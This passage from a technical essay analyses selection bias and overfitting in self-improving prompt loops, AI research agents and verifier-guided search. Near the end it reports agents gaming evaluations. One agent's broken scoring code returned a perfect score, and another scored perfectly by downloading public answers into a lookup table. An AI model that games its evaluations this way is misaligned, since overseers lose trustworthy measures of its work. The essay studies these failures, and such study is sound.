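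reward + γ × Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a′).

If the errors of Q_A and Q_B are independent, Q_B is no more likely to overrate the actions that Q_A overrates than to overrate any others. An agent that chose programs with one reward model and evaluated them with an independent one would value both libraries at 0.

The remaining bias is downward, relative to the quality of the best candidate. When quality and error both have variance 1, a double estimate for the winner of ten candidates averages 1.09, which is correct for the candidate chosen, but the truly best one averages 1.54. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) notes that replacing overestimation with underestimation is not always desirable, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can make learning settle on any of several wrong solutions.

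If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the original overestimate remains, and the libraries appear to be worth 0.74 and 0.42. Double DQN, a version of double Q-learning for neural networks, chooses actions with one network and evaluates them with an older copy of it. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes Double DQN as only a partial correction.

*Maxmin Q-learning* instead uses the minimum of several estimates, which helps against rare, very large errors. If two independent scorers each make such an error on one program in 100, both do so on the same program only once in 10,000. But when errors are standard normal, the lower of two scores is 0.56 too low on average.

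Double estimation doesn't fix a bad choice caused by a large scoring error. In the wild-error example, a second, independent scorer would correctly value the top-scoring of 1,000 programs at 0.2 on average, but choosing by posterior mean would have selected a program worth 1.88.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

In the self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied, a language model keeps a rewrite of its own instructions if it scores better on a set of test items. They model each round as a selection among K rewrites. All the rewrites compete with the same current instruction on the same items, so part of the error is common to all of them. If the selection uses fresh items, the measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite exceeds its true gain by an average of

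(1 − h) × √(s² + u²) × κ, where h = s²/(s² + u²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, u is the standard deviation of the part of the error that differs between rewrites, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (about 1.03 when K = 4). The factor h is the usual shrinkage factor, applied to a rewrite's lead over the others in its round.

In one of their settings, s was 7.1 percentage points after the first round. Suppose a measured gain has a variance of 0.1 per item, about the middle of the range they observed, and half of that variance differs between rewrites. With 16 items, u is then 5.6 points, and the measured gain of the best of four rewrites is 3.6 points too high. With 256 items, it is 0.3 points too high.

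Keeping only changes that appear to help makes the problem worse. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard error of the measured gain. It passes only if the measurement error exceeds one standard error, which happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages 1.53 standard errors. With 16 items the standard error here is 7.9 points, so a rewrite that lowers accuracy by 7.9 points and passes appears, on average, to raise it by about 4.

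Harmful rewrites were common in the experiments. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but afterward only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction. If the errors are independent, the best rule for a single round is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × (standard error)² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite. In the same setting μ was −9.4 points, which gives a threshold of about 12 points with 16 items and less than 1 with 256.

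Hu and Tang compared the model with changes that real loops accepted in their first round. With 16 test items, the loops overstated those changes by 9.1 points on average, close to the model's prediction of 9.0, though individual settings differed from the model by several points. The model fit later changes less well because the loops reuse their test items. When the loop had already selected the current instruction, it overstated accepted changes by 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7 for fresh items.

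One possible reason is what they call *lock-in*. The current instruction won partly through luck on these items, so new rewrites have to beat an inflated score. After 11 to 20 rounds with 16 items, the inflation averaged 13.6 points. At that level, a rewrite that was truly 10 points better, with no luck of its own, would still score 3.6 points lower. Lock-in can block improvements, but it also protects the loop from harmful changes. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, since few late rewrites were real improvements. Drawing new items every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

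They also tested stricter rules for accepting the best rewrite. The table compares the accuracy gains from these rules on fresh items with the gains from *greedy* loops, which accept any measured improvement. All the loops used 16 items to select rewrites.

| Rule | Condition for accepting a rewrite | Difference from greedy (points, ± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian threshold | Posterior mean and measured gain both positive, with a prior from a pilot study | −2.1 ± 1.1 |
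| Select, then confirm | Best on half of the items and better than the current instruction on the other half | −1.6 ± 1.2 |
| McNemar's test | Statistically significant improvement | −7.4 and −12.3 on question classification, with a small and a larger model |

None of the rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. McNemar's test is too strict for 16 items, because a rewrite needs a measured gain of at least 31 points to pass, for example by correcting five answers and breaking none. The Bayesian threshold improved isolated decisions on fresh items, but in a loop that reuses its items, lock-in may already act as a threshold, and adding another could reject too many good changes.

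The scores also exaggerated progress in GEPA, an established program that evolves prompts. With 16 validation items, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on question classification when the real gain was 19.2, and a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' messages when the real gain was 1.2. More validation items made the reported gains much more accurate but did not detectably improve GEPA's final prompts, partly because GEPA could test many more candidates on the same budget when it used fewer items.

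### Validation scores in AI research agents

AI research agents train machine-learning models, score them on validation data and build on the best ones. MLE-bench tests such agents on past Kaggle competitions, where a separate test set determines the medals. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Real agents can't see test scores, but the gap shows how much was lost by selecting on validation scores.

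Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, examined the cause of this gap. In one version of their system, the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. In the other, the system fixed the split once, hid the labels and calculated every score itself. It also reserved a separate part of the data for choosing the final submission. The average percentile on the Kaggle leaderboards was:

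| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed evaluation, results kept improving. Choosing the final submission using the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as using the reserved data, so the agents had not overfitted much to the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the earlier stagnation on inconsistent evaluation, which let candidates win because of lucky splits and faulty scoring code. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

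Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, likewise found almost no overfitting when agents saw only their models' scores. Their eight tasks included image classification, language modeling and reward modeling, mostly with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. Agents performed as well when told only whether a model had beaten the previous best.

This feedback reveals so little that they can bound the overfitting. If an agent submits at most T models and the current one is its j-th improvement, there are at most N possible histories of feedback, where N is the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n validation examples, the gap between validation and true performance is at most

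√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Allowing for up to seven improvements in 50 submissions, 5,000 examples guarantee a gap of at most 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same formula gives 83 points for 16 examples, which is no useful guarantee. The small gaps here and the large ones in Hu and Tang's loops are therefore compatible.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. To detect this, they had a new agent rebuild each model without the validation data, from a description of at most 128 tokens (word fragments). The rebuilt model fell clearly short at all 38 checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64. The test works because a short description can usually convey a strategy that really works,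 but not the advantage gained from memorized examples.

### When a verifier prunes the search

Search can also fail by discarding good candidates early. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied *beam search*, which extends several partial solutions one step at a time and keeps those that a verifier scores highest. They compared it with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently, and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. They used two verifiers, one that estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer and one that judged whether each step was correct. The table shows beam search's coverage minus sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark.

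| Verifier | Complete solutions | Easiest problems | Middle level | Hardest problems | Hardest, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the final result | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Predicts the final result | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Judges each step | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Judges each step | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search helped when it could return only one solution, but it fell far behind when it could return 32. For the verifier that predicts the final result, 77% to 89% of the failures involved a step where the search discarded every promising partial solution it had. Even a 5% chance of this at each step would leave a search with only a 60% chance of still having a promising path after ten steps.

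Coverage favors plain sampling because it doesn't account for the risk that a user who needs one answer will pick a wrong one from the 32. The models and verifiers were also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The result matters most where a reliable final check exists, such as a proof checker, because aggressive pruning can remove the only solution that would have passed.

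Yu, Li and Wang reduced the damage by keeping some lower-scoring paths. When they chose paths at random, with higher-scoring paths more likely to be chosen, promising paths survived 2 to 12 percentage points more often, depending on the task and the amount of randomness. A discount could have a similar effect if it made two paths' scores nearly equal when the difference between them is mostly error.

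### How one large error can fix the path

A longer search is more likely to include a very large scoring error, especially when the errors have a heavy tail. Suppose a search scores 20 programs at each of 20 steps, 400 in total. With standard normal errors, the median of the largest error is 1.8 in a single step and 2.9 over the whole search. With Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom), the medians are 2.8 and 8.5.

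In the wild-error example, about 0.28% of programs score above 6. The chance of at least one such score is 5% in a single step and 67% over all 400 programs. Suppose the search keeps the top scorer and its original score. Only about 1 in 90,000 programs with an ordinary error scores above 6. So if new programs are no better on average, only another program with a wild error is likely to replace one that scored above 6.

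The search has to apply the discount each time it decides which programs to keep. Discounting the leader's score only at the end would give the right forecast of 0.34 for a score of 6, but by then the search may have discarded a program that scored 4 and was worth 1.87, and spent its remaining steps revising the wrong one. Revisions may also preserve whatever caused the reward model's error, so that a whole family of programs has inflated scores that seem to confirm the original result.

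Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a case from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent's program stored the correct labels as text, but its scoring code expected numbers. As a result, the scoring code returned an error of 0.0, the best possible value, whatever the model predicted. No later program could beat that score, so a search that relied on it would have kept an unremarkable model indefinitely. Calculating the score outside the agent's program prevents this particular failure.

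Another protection is to score each new leader again before building on it. This adds 20 scores to the original 400, one per step, but it helps only if the second score doesn't repeat the error in the first.

### What fresh evaluation data can correct

Rescoring a candidate on fresh test items removes the effect of its luck on the old ones. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions of their loops on 64 items never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items used for its candidates. The fresh scores removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about the size of a typical gain, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

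Zhang and colleagues use fresh questions to evaluate a fixed shortlist of prompts from one run of a search. They guarantee their confidence intervals only for that shortlist, and another run might find better or worse prompts. Their theory also requires the weights on the prompts to change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover a rule that always takes the top scorer.

Once a search has used labeled items to choose among candidates, those items no longer provide a fresh check on the result. A system with few labeled items therefore has to divide them between guiding the search and checking its result. Using more items for guidance can help. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer that Hu and Tang tested, gained 11.4 points on question classification with 256 selection items, but only 5.8 points with 16.

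Adding new test items doesn't correct an error that the evaluation repeats on every item. If a reward model overrates programs with long comments, it will still overrate them when it scores them on another thousand dates. Leaked answers cause a similar problem. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 research tasks, it beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found contaminated data or other unfair advantages in five of those. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the public answers and building a lookup table. Hiding the labels did not prevent this. The evaluators would have needed questions whose answers the agent could not find, which rules out new questions from the same public dataset.
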